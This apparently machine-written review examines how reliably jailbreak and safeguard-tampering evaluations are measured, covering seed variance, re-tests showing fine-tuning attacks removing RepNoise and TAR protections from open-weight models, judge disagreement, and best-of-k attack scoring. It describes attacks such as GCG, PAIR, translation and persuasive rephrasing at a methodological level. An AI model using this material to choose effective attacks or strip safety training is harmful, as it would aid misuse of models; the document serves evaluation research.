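An ASR over 100 separate searches is steadier, but how much steadier depends on the success rate. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the standard deviation between runs was about 16% of the average score. For the genetic search on Vicuna, it is about 4% of the ASR. On Llama 2 it is 20%, because the standard deviation is about the same but the ASR is much lower. A reported drop in ASR from 15% to 10% on a model like Llama 2 is therefore less reliable than the number of behaviors suggests.

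Reinforcement learning benchmarks also average over separate runs, since an algorithm trains from scratch on each game. But Atari 100k has only 26 games, and one extreme score can dominate the mean. In a jailbreak benchmark with 100 behaviors, no single behavior can change the ASR by more than 1 percentage point. The expected median score on Atari 100k also depends on the number of runs, while the expected ASR does not, because the ASR is a plain average.

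Much of this advantage disappears when a paper breaks its results down by type of harm. In a category of ten behaviors, an attack as consistent as the genetic search on Vicuna has a standard deviation of 8.5 points from run to run. If two equally good attacks of this kind are each run once, their scores will often differ by 10 points by chance, and occasionally by more than 20.

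## Can a defense look strong because of one lucky run?

Some published defenses have looked strong because of one lucky run. In the best-documented case, researchers repeated the original tests of two defenses with five random seeds each, and the most successful attack runs removed most or nearly all of the protection.

When a training run fails in reinforcement learning, the new method's score drops, so its developers have a reason to find out why. Developers of a new defense have little reason to retry a failed attack, even if it failed by chance, because the failure improves the defense's score.

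### Luck in training and luck in testing

Chance affects both the training of a defended model and the attacks used to test it. Suppose researchers train $D$ models with the same defense and attack each one $A$ times. Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the standard deviation between trained models and $\sigma_{\text{attack}}$ the standard deviation between attack runs on one model. The standard error of the overall average is then

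$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{attack}}^2}{DA}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 10 points both between trained models and between attack runs on the same model, attacking one trained model five times gives a standard error of 11 points. Attacking five trained models once each gives 6.3 points with the same number of attack runs. More attacks on a single model cannot bring the standard error below 10 points.

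Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company about to release one model needs to know how well that model resists jailbreaks, so it should repeat the attack but can skip the retraining. A paper that recommends a method makes a claim about every model trained that way, just as a reinforcement learning paper makes a claim about an algorithm rather than one agent.

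Chance differences between training runs can be small. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) twice with the same recipe. Across 13 families of attacks, the success rates against the two versions differed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Adding examples of injected text to the training data cut the average success rate on five of those families from 31.2% to 2.7%. The researchers trained this hardened version only once, but a chance difference of the size they measured could not explain a drop of 28.5 points.

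The effect is larger in other cases. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) studied privacy attacks, which try to work out whether a text was in a model's training data. The researchers trained the target model three times with different random seeds and scored each attack on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best attack scored 0.884 on one of the trained models and 0.828 and 0.827 on the other two. The bootstrap uncertainty for each score was only about 0.002, because the bootstrap resampled the test examples for a single trained model and did not capture differences between training runs. The five attacks ranked in the same order under all three seeds.

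Luck in testing can change the conclusion even when the model stays the same. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tested an attack that disturbs a model's internal activations. It compared a base version of Llama 3.1 with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On one of the paper's two measures, the success rates were:

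| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| Version with safety training | 42% | 56% | 65% |

Safety training seems to lower the attack's success rate by 24 points with seed 42 but raise it by 10 points with seed 48. The main results in the paper all use seed 42. On the other measure, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time on both versions under every seed, so the two versions could differ by at most 8 points.

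### The re-test of RepNoise and TAR

The main example is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Input and output filters don't protect these models, because an attacker running a private copy can leave the filters out. The attacker can also fine-tune the copy on harmful examples until it stops refusing. This isn't strictly a jailbreak, since it changes the model rather than the input, but researchers evaluate defenses against it in much the same way.

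Two defenses from 2024 were meant to survive such fine-tuning. Representation Noising (RepNoise) trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful material look like random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) first removes hazardous knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the knowledge is hard to restore. Its developers reported that it resisted most of 28 attacks.

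Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Peter Henderson, a co-author, also led the 2017 study "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters". The team used the developers' released defended models, code, data and attack settings. The only substantive change was that the team shuffled the fine-tuning examples, and they ran each attack with five seeds.

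The original tests had no such randomness. The RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding. The TAR code was supposed to shuffle the examples, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the program could undo the shuffling or override the chosen seed. They reran the RepNoise code without changes and got the published result again, as anyone would have, but every run used the same ordering of the data.

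The test for TAR was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored about 71%, and TAR reduced this to roughly the level of guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original paper, where two had restored none of the lost accuracy and the third had reached about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, enough to restore about three quarters of the accuracy TAR had removed.

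The RepNoise evaluation used a classifier to score how harmful the model's answers were. It covered three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. At two of them, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

The published numbers for both defenses fell within the range of the five new runs, so the re-test gives no reason to think the developers misreported anything. The re-test does show how little one run can reveal. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of breaking a defense in each run. A researcher who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defense hold. With five runs, the chance of never seeing it fail is still 33%, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%.

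TAR's 28 attacks don't solve this problem. For the biology model, 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Testing many settings shows whether they matter, but not how much the result for any one setting would change with another seed.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why the attacks on TAR were erratic. In two of the settings, the model's error rose sharply during the first few steps of fine-tuning. They suspect that these steps damaged the model by changing its weights too much, which would make the attack fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. When they stabilized the start of training, the attack recovered most of the accuracy every time. The large spread between seeds was therefore a sign that the attack was poorly tuned and that a more careful attacker could succeed reliably.

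In master's-level research at MIT, Zhang (2025, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Neither study retrained the defenses, so neither shows how much a second RepNoise or TAR model would differ from the released one.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

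Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless, and the amount of damage depends partly on luck. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on each of two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, using five random seeds for each pairing. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled.

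Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect depended on the seed. The largest difference was in a small Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another after the same fine-tuning on the same data.

Some of that gap comes from chance in the test rather than in training, because the models sampled their responses. If this sampling were the only source of chance and affected each request independently, the standard deviation would be at most 2 points, and five results would span at most about 5 points on average. The observed gap was 9 points, but it was the largest among many combinations, so it overstates the typical gap.

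Fraser and colleagues tested the two sources of variation separately. With the temperature at zero, only the training seed could change the score, and the scores still varied. When they tested the same model five times at a higher temperature, the scores also varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They warn that this variation is enough to affect how a researcher interprets the results. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who tested one model at each temperature could have concluded the opposite.

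### A ranking that changed with the seed

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares RepNoise with a new defense called BECON. BECON trains a model so that small changes to its weights only slightly improve its performance on harmful examples, which should slow an attacker's fine-tuning. The harmful score is the percentage of 699 malicious questions for which a classifier flags the model's answer as unsafe, so lower is better.

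The main comparison for open-weight models used one seed. In it, RepNoise beat BECON by a wide margin against two of the stronger attacks, one with longer training and one with larger training steps. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated both comparisons with two more seeds:

| Attack | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
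| Longer training | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
| Larger steps | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Larger steps | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

RepNoise beat BECON by 12 and 25 points on the first seed and lost by 9 to 20 points on the others. A paper with only one seed would have reported a clear advantage for one defense or the other against these attacks, depending on the seed.

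The results from three seeds do not establish that BECON is better on average. Against the attack with longer training, its mean is about 7 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 30 points in RepNoise's favor to 43 in BECON's. Against the attack with larger steps, the means are nearly equal. There is stronger evidence that RepNoise is less consistent. If chance affected each of the 699 questions separately, the standard deviation would be at most 1.9 points. BECON's standard deviations are within that limit, while RepNoise's are roughly eight and ten times the limit.

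RepNoise did unusually well against both attacks under the first seed and much worse under the other two. The first seed may have produced an especially robust RepNoise model, which both attacks then faced. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they changed the seed for the defense, the attack or both, so the cause could also be something the attacks shared, such as the order of the data.

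Their choice of what to repeat also favored BECON. RepNoise had the lower score in two other attack settings, by about 7 and 2 points, but they repeated only the two comparisons that RepNoise had won by the most. If researchers repeat only the comparisons that their own method lost, extra seeds can overturn that method's losses but not its wins. The bias may have done little harm here, because if the first seed favored RepNoise in general, it would have made BECON's other leads look too small.

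Some defenses vary less from seed to seed. In another experiment in the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simplified version of BECON under three seeds and tested it against user data that contained some harmful examples. It lowered the harmful score by 11 to 27 points compared with ordinary training. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.5 points, so three seeds are more than enough to establish an effect this large.

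Training time is not a strong reason to skip retraining for models with around 7 billion parameters. On a Llama 2 model of that size, training took 2.6 hours for RepNoise, 2.7 for TAR and 5.7 for BECON. Retraining the largest models would take far more computation.

### What a defense is worth if it sometimes fails

Defenders can reasonably object that a safeguard doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some defenses may make attacks take more effort on average, even if they offer no security in the worst case. Zhang likewise found that models with TAR were more resistant than models with no safeguard. If an attack works in one run out of five, an attacker needs five runs on average instead of one.

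How much this helps depends on the cost of a run. In the re-tests, each attack on RepNoise used one GPU and each attack on TAR used four, so a few more tries would not deter anyone who could afford the first. An attacker can also check whether a run has worked, keep the successful model and share it, so the worst result matters more than the average against a deliberate attacker. The average is more relevant to accidental damage, because a developer who fine-tunes a model once on harmless data, as in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, isn't searching for the most harmful seed.

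Another objection is that the RepNoise and TAR papers never promised protection against everything. Both considered only fine-tuning attacks. The RepNoise paper noted that high learning rates could break the defense, and the TAR paper's own results showed that a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources largely defeated TAR. Qi and colleagues agree that limited claims are legitimate and compare them to safe ratings. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though a longer attack might open it.

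However, the seed re-tests stayed within those limits because they reused the developers' own attacks. TAR's developers had claimed that it resisted fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps. Each attack in the re-test took 1,000 steps, so even an attacker who needed all five runs would have used no more than 5,000.

Later evidence supports the view that these defenses delay the damage from fine-tuning rather than prevent it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six other defenses to four open models and attacked each defended model in three settings, fine-tuning for much longer than many of the original tests had. They scored responses from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. Most of the defenses delayed the damage, but in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1, in the most aggressive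 setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run. Luck can't plausibly explain an increase in all 72, but it could affect the results for individual defenses. The clearest exception was a defense called VAA on the model Zephyr, which never scored above 0.07 in any of the three settings. VAA also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions from 66% to 43% before any attack. Three low scores are better evidence than one, but an attack with an even chance of failing each time would still fail all three times in one case out of eight.

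## How much do judges, prompt sets and implementation details move the success rate?

Changing the judge can move an attack's success rate by more than 90 percentage points, and one mistake in the attack's code can move it by almost 30. For comparison, runs of a genetic search on 100 behaviors had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The judge and the code shift every run in the same direction, so running more seeds would not remove their effects. The choice of prompts usually matters less, but more seeds don't remove its effect either.

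### One set of responses, three success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which applies the written criteria of the StrongREJECT benchmark. These cover whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

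The table gives the average ASR over the three models for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last when a language model was the judge. Persuasive rephrasing went from seventh to first. All three judging methods drew on the same responses, although they chose differently among them when an attack had produced several. Random variation in the attacks therefore can't explain the 93-point gap. Even if the researchers had rerun the translation attack for each judge, random variation between attempts would have given each average a standard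 deviation of at most about 4 points.

The researchers read the 50 final responses that one model, Vicuna, gave to the translation attack. In 31 of them, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no harmful answer.

None of the three methods is always the strictest. The classifier rejected every response to the fictional scenario, while the language model accepted 37.3%. The language model's verdicts aren't a reliable reference, because the researchers did not systematically check them against human labels. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasive attack, which may have helped that attack rank first.

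In two other studies, keyword matching agreed with human labels on 56% of responses (*JailbreakBench*, 2024) and 62% (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, 2026). The second study's error rates imply that human raters considered 38 of its 100 responses harmful. On the same responses, keyword matching would have given an ASR of 66%, and a GPT-4 judge 36%.

Researchers still use keyword matching because it is free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used it as the main measure for about 215,000 responses and a language-model judge as a second measure.

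Two modern judges can also disagree widely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million responses from one model. Granite labeled 4.4% of them unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier from Mazeika and colleagues labeled 0.3% unsafe. The model gave 30,000 responses to each of 400 prompts, so sampling more responses to the same prompts would hardly change either percentage.

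### How judges compare with human raters

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that human raters had already labeled. Precision is the share of flagged responses that the raters also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge caught. The raters considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, gives the ASR that each judge would have reported:

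| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three judges with low recall are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better. The classifier had an advantage because its developers had collected these 596 responses to validate it. Gao found that adding harmless text around a harmful answer often changed the small models' verdicts but rarely changed the classifier's.

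Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this lowers the ASR from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For a judge with low recall, the correction makes the estimate slightly worse, because the judge's main error is missing harmful answers.

Precision also depends on the share of responses that are harmful, so researchers can't safely carry it over from one attack to another. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's data. If its error rates were the same on an attack for which only 10% of responses are harmful, the measured ASR would be 24%. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would give 20%, still twice the true value.

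Error rates can change as well, because attacks and target models produce different kinds of text. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 behaviors from HarmBench. StrongREJECT's own judge screened the responses first, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless responses, but this doesn't fit its counts or its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer.)

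Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the rated responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. For requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

These results don't mean that judges guess on every response, because the sample left out everything the first judge considered safe, including obvious refusals that almost any judge would recognize. The sample also contained many of the first judge's mistakes, which similar judges may repeat. Both facts help explain why the same classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. But a reported ASR depends on the flagged responses, so poor accuracy on them can distort it even when overall accuracy is high.

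Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* illustrates this with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent and an attack gets 50 attempts per behavior, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

An attack that never works would therefore appear to succeed on about 40% of behaviors. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per behavior, had the highest ASR before they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterward. That correction can lower the ASR too much when a behavior has several flagged responses, since only one of them has to be harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per behavior to make it more likely that at least one is a real success.

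Some researchers use a panel of judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different vendors rate the response harmful. In an earlier panel of three, one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses, so it contributed almost nothing.

Using judges from several vendors protects against errors peculiar to one judge, but not against errors that judges share. Schwinn and colleagues found that when three of their four judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on such responses.

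A comparison between two defenses can depend on the judge, because the gap between judges differs across attacks and models. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT's judge on 5.3 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. Success rates were lower under StrongREJECT's judge throughout, but the gap varied, reaching about 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

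### Seeds and judges on the same requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how random seeds affect models' responses to individual requests. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

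Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, and the average was 24.9%. Many of these label changes involved partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, the average fell to 17.8%, and when he counted it as refusal, it fell to 11.4%.

Changing only the seed had a smaller effect. Between seeds, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the judge, which ran at its provider's default temperature. At temperature 0, one model gave the same response all five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them.

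As with the genetic search, changes in individual labels mostly cancel out in the total. Llama 3.1 fully complied in 5.9% of its responses. If chance affects each request independently, the standard deviation of that rate over 876 requests is at most 0.8 percentage points.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. Two judges labeled the same 35,005 responses from two of the models. A large Llama model labeled 13.0% of the responses as at least partly compliant, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 19.6% that way. They agreed on 89% of the labels, but most of their disagreements went in the same direction, so a larger sample would not have closed the gap.

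### The choice of prompts

Larsen's results also depend on which requests he included. Requests for copyrighted material made up 112 of the 876, and the model fully complied with them 45.9% of the time. They seem to account for most of the full compliance in the study, so leaving them out would make the model look much safer. Beyer and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright behaviors when they compared judges.

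Beyer and colleagues found that many papers test only part of a benchmark, often without explaining how they chose the prompts. Common benchmarks have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±15 percentage points with 40 prompts and ±4 with 500.

Running an attack again on the same prompts removes only part of this uncertainty. The correlation $\phi$ between two runs shows how much. If a study draws $n$ new behaviors and runs a separate search for each, the variance of its ASR has two parts:

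$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \underbrace{\frac{(1-\phi)\,p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{luck in the run}} + \underbrace{\frac{\phi\,p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{choice of behaviors}}.$$

For the genetic search on Vicuna, $p$ was 0.74 and $\phi$ was 0.62. With 100 behaviors, randomness between runs gives the success rate a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the choice of behaviors gives it one of 3.5 points. Unlimited reruns would eliminate only the first. The variation from the choice of behaviors partly cancels when two attacks are compared on the same behaviors, but not when two papers use different sets.

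Beyer and colleagues also reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2024, Guan and colleagues had reported that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a chart of the results on public data:

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
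|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Answered harmless requests | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The public data therefore supported only the first half of the claim. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so o1 may still have been better. A test that compared the two models' answers request by request might have detected a smaller difference, but the chart gave only totals.

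The first result depended on the automated judge. Human raters, who also labeled the responses, found that o1 resisted 92% of the harmful requests and Claude 90%. Using their labels raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.38. The judge's figures were too low for both models, by about 11 points for Claude and less than 5 for o1. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original conclusion sound, because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

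A prompt set can also favor a defense whose developers trained on similar material. GCG and many other attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase supplied by the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues found that some models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to begin with that phrase, even in response to a harmless request. An attack that aims for the phrase would make such a model look more robust than it is, whatever the random seed.

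### The number of attempts

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also reversed a ranking by changing how many attempts two attacks could make. One attack repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other places it in a fictional scenario. The language-model judge scored both on Vicuna:

| Attempts allowed | Rewriting | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Original: up to 25 responses for rewriting, one for the scenario | 64% | 32% |
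| Revised: up to five responses for each | 16% | 66% |

The researchers ran each version once on 50 requests. The standard error of each difference is about 9 points, so random variation in individual responses is unlikely to have reversed the order. The number of responses may not be the only cause, because rewriting originally ran five separate searches and the revised version ran one, so it also had four fewer starting points.

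Another experiment used no jailbreak. When the researchers sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 chat once, none of the three scoring methods recorded a success. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the ASR rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. It was about 42% in an informal reading by hand. More attempts exposed some harmful answers, but they also gave each scoring method more chances to make a mistake.

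### Differences in the code

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 with 100 HarmBench prompts and varied details that papers often don't report. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable setups, which differed in the template that formats the conversation, the numerical precision of the model, or the filter that removes inputs no user could type. Leaving out the system message, which gives the model its general instructions, lowered the rate to 47%.

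They report no repeated seeds, so some of the 14-point range may be luck. If the five setups were equally good, the best and worst would still differ by an average of about 6 points from luck alone, assuming GCG is as consistent as the genetic search, and by about 10 points in the least consistent case. The drop to 47% is so large that luck in separate searches is unlikely to have caused it.

A second experiment measured the effect of a single implementation mistake. Llama 2 begins its responses with a whitespace token that is invisible in the final text. GCG succeeded on 91% of behaviors when the code accounted for this token and on 63% when it didn't. The 28-point gap is about five standard errors.

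Implementation differences changed scores by a larger factor in reinforcement learning. The highest-scoring version of TRPO on HalfCheetah averaged more than nine times the score of the lowest, while the correct GCG code succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the faulty code. A success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two versions of a strong attack can be. Measured in standard errors, the two gaps are similar, with the TRPO gap at about six.

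### Rebuilding 30 published attacks

If small details matter this much, published attacks should be hard to reproduce. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from their papers and, where available, the original code. It tested each rebuilt attack with the original paper's target model and prompts and, where feasible, the same judge.

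On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The typical gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10.

Much of the typical gap could be due to chance. Two runs of the same attack with a true success rate of 85% would differ on average by up to 4 points with 100 prompts and up to 6 points with 50. Chance is less likely to explain the gaps of 16 to 20 points.

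The near-zero average also slightly overstates how closely the reproductions matched the published results. Fang and colleagues gave an attack an extra round of repairs if it scored more than 10 points below the published result, but not if it scored too high. Six attacks got the extra round, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points, which is still small.

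Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once with the original code as well. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. One attack gained 48.6 points. They chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published results by a wide margin, so the average benefit is probably smaller for other attacks. Still, a paper's text can leave out details that strongly affect the result, as Henderson and colleagues had found in reinforcement learning.

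None of the 30 attacks was gradient-based, so the study can't show whether GCG results would be as easy to reproduce. Those results depend on details such as the whitespace token.

### Can the field make progress with imperfect measurements?

Beyer and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position. Small prompt sets need less compute, which matters because a standard GCG attack takes about 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. Researchers with little computing power can use small sets to test ideas quickly and still detect large effects. With 50 prompts per attack, the standard error of the difference in success rate is at most 10 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 40 points. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that used 50 prompts to show convincingly that attacks tailored to each model reach very high success rates.

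This protects against random error but not bias. The translation attack's 96% was a very large effect, and most of it disappeared when the researchers used a stricter judge. Small sets also don't always save computation overall, because when each paper picks its own prompts, the next group has to rerun every earlier method to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed set for quick experiments and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

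Another objection is that no judge can be perfect, because language is ambiguous and people disagree about what counts as harmful. On this view, researchers can only keep improving judges, as they have since the days of keyword matching. Beyer and colleagues also note that image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception. A field can progress with flawed measurements if later work exposes the mistakes. But readers still have little reason to trust a 5-point lead in a single paper, when a different judge or version of the code could reverse it.

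## Should an attack be scored by its average run or its best run?

Researchers should use the average run to compare attacks, and the best of several attempts to judge whether a defense can stop someone who keeps trying. The best attempt matters for a defense because an attacker who wants one harmful answer can ignore nine refusals and keep the tenth response. This reasoning doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, where someone who trains an agent once gets a typical run, so the best of ten seeds is a poor guide to the algorithm.

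### When the best run misleads

Suppose two attacks are equally good, and the ASR of each has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. A research group runs its own attack ten times and reports the best result, but runs the other attack only once. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the group's attack will lead by about 9 points on average. It will score higher in ten of eleven comparisons, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest.

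Even if both attacks get ten runs, the best-of-ten score will favor whichever varies more.

A high total is also of little use to most attackers, because someone who wants an answer to one request cares only whether any attempt worked on that request, not how the same run did on the other 99 behaviors in a benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues note that papers use "Top-1" both for the ASR of the single best variant of an attack and for the share of behaviors on which at least one variant succeeds. These measures differ for Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search on Vicuna, where a run broke about 74 of 100 behaviors. The better of two runs would break about 76 on average, but the two runs together would break about 81.

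### Retrying and recognizing success

An attacker benefits from many attempts only if they can recognize one that worked. The size of this effect is clearest in programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave a language model 164 programming problems, each with tests that check whether a program works. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. Picking one of the 100 programs without the tests, by highest average log-probability, gave a correct program on only 44.5% of the problems.

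Some attackers can check answers with a comparable test, for instance by running the software they asked for. Others ask about a field they don't know and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so scoring the attack by the best of 100 attempts overstates the danger they pose.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that when a separate classifier picked the most promising of many responses, the ASR was only modestly lower than when the judge picked. However, the classifier's developers had trained it in the same way as the judge and on similar data, so it probably shared many of the judge's mistakes.

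Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak only if all $k$ checks succeed, which is the opposite of scoring it by its best attempt. They describe a prompt that works in five of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 99.9% of the time, and all ten succeed 0.1% of the time. They are right that a reliable prompt is more dangerous than one that works only occasionally. But if one person shares the prompt and each recipient tries it once, about half of them will succeed, and neither rule measures that rate. Requiring every attempt to succeed makes sense when a single failure would ruin the attacker's plan.

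### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt on a behavior succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

ASR@k is the average of this chance over all behaviors in the benchmark. It depends on how the success chances differ between behaviors, so the ordinary ASR, which is ASR@1, does not determine it. The three benchmarks below all have an ASR@1 of 10%:

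| Success chance per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every behavior | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% for half the behaviors, 0 for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% for a tenth of the behaviors, 0 for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. An attack with an ASR@1 of 10% can have any ASR@10 from 10% to 65%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, at each of dozens of decoding settings. The average chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from almost zero to slightly more for others. A request with a 3% chance of success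 per attempt has a 78% chance of at least one success in 49. (On a smaller Llama 2 model, the single-response rate also rose with temperature.) A paper that reported only the mean would have missed most of the change, and one that reported only the best of 49 could have given the impression that the decoding setting made each response more harmful.

The obvious way to estimate ASR@k is to make $k$ attempts on each behavior and count those with a success. This is correct on average but noisy, since each behavior contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues recommend making more attempts than $k$. With $n$ attempts on a behavior, of which $c$ succeed, the estimate for that behavior is

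$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

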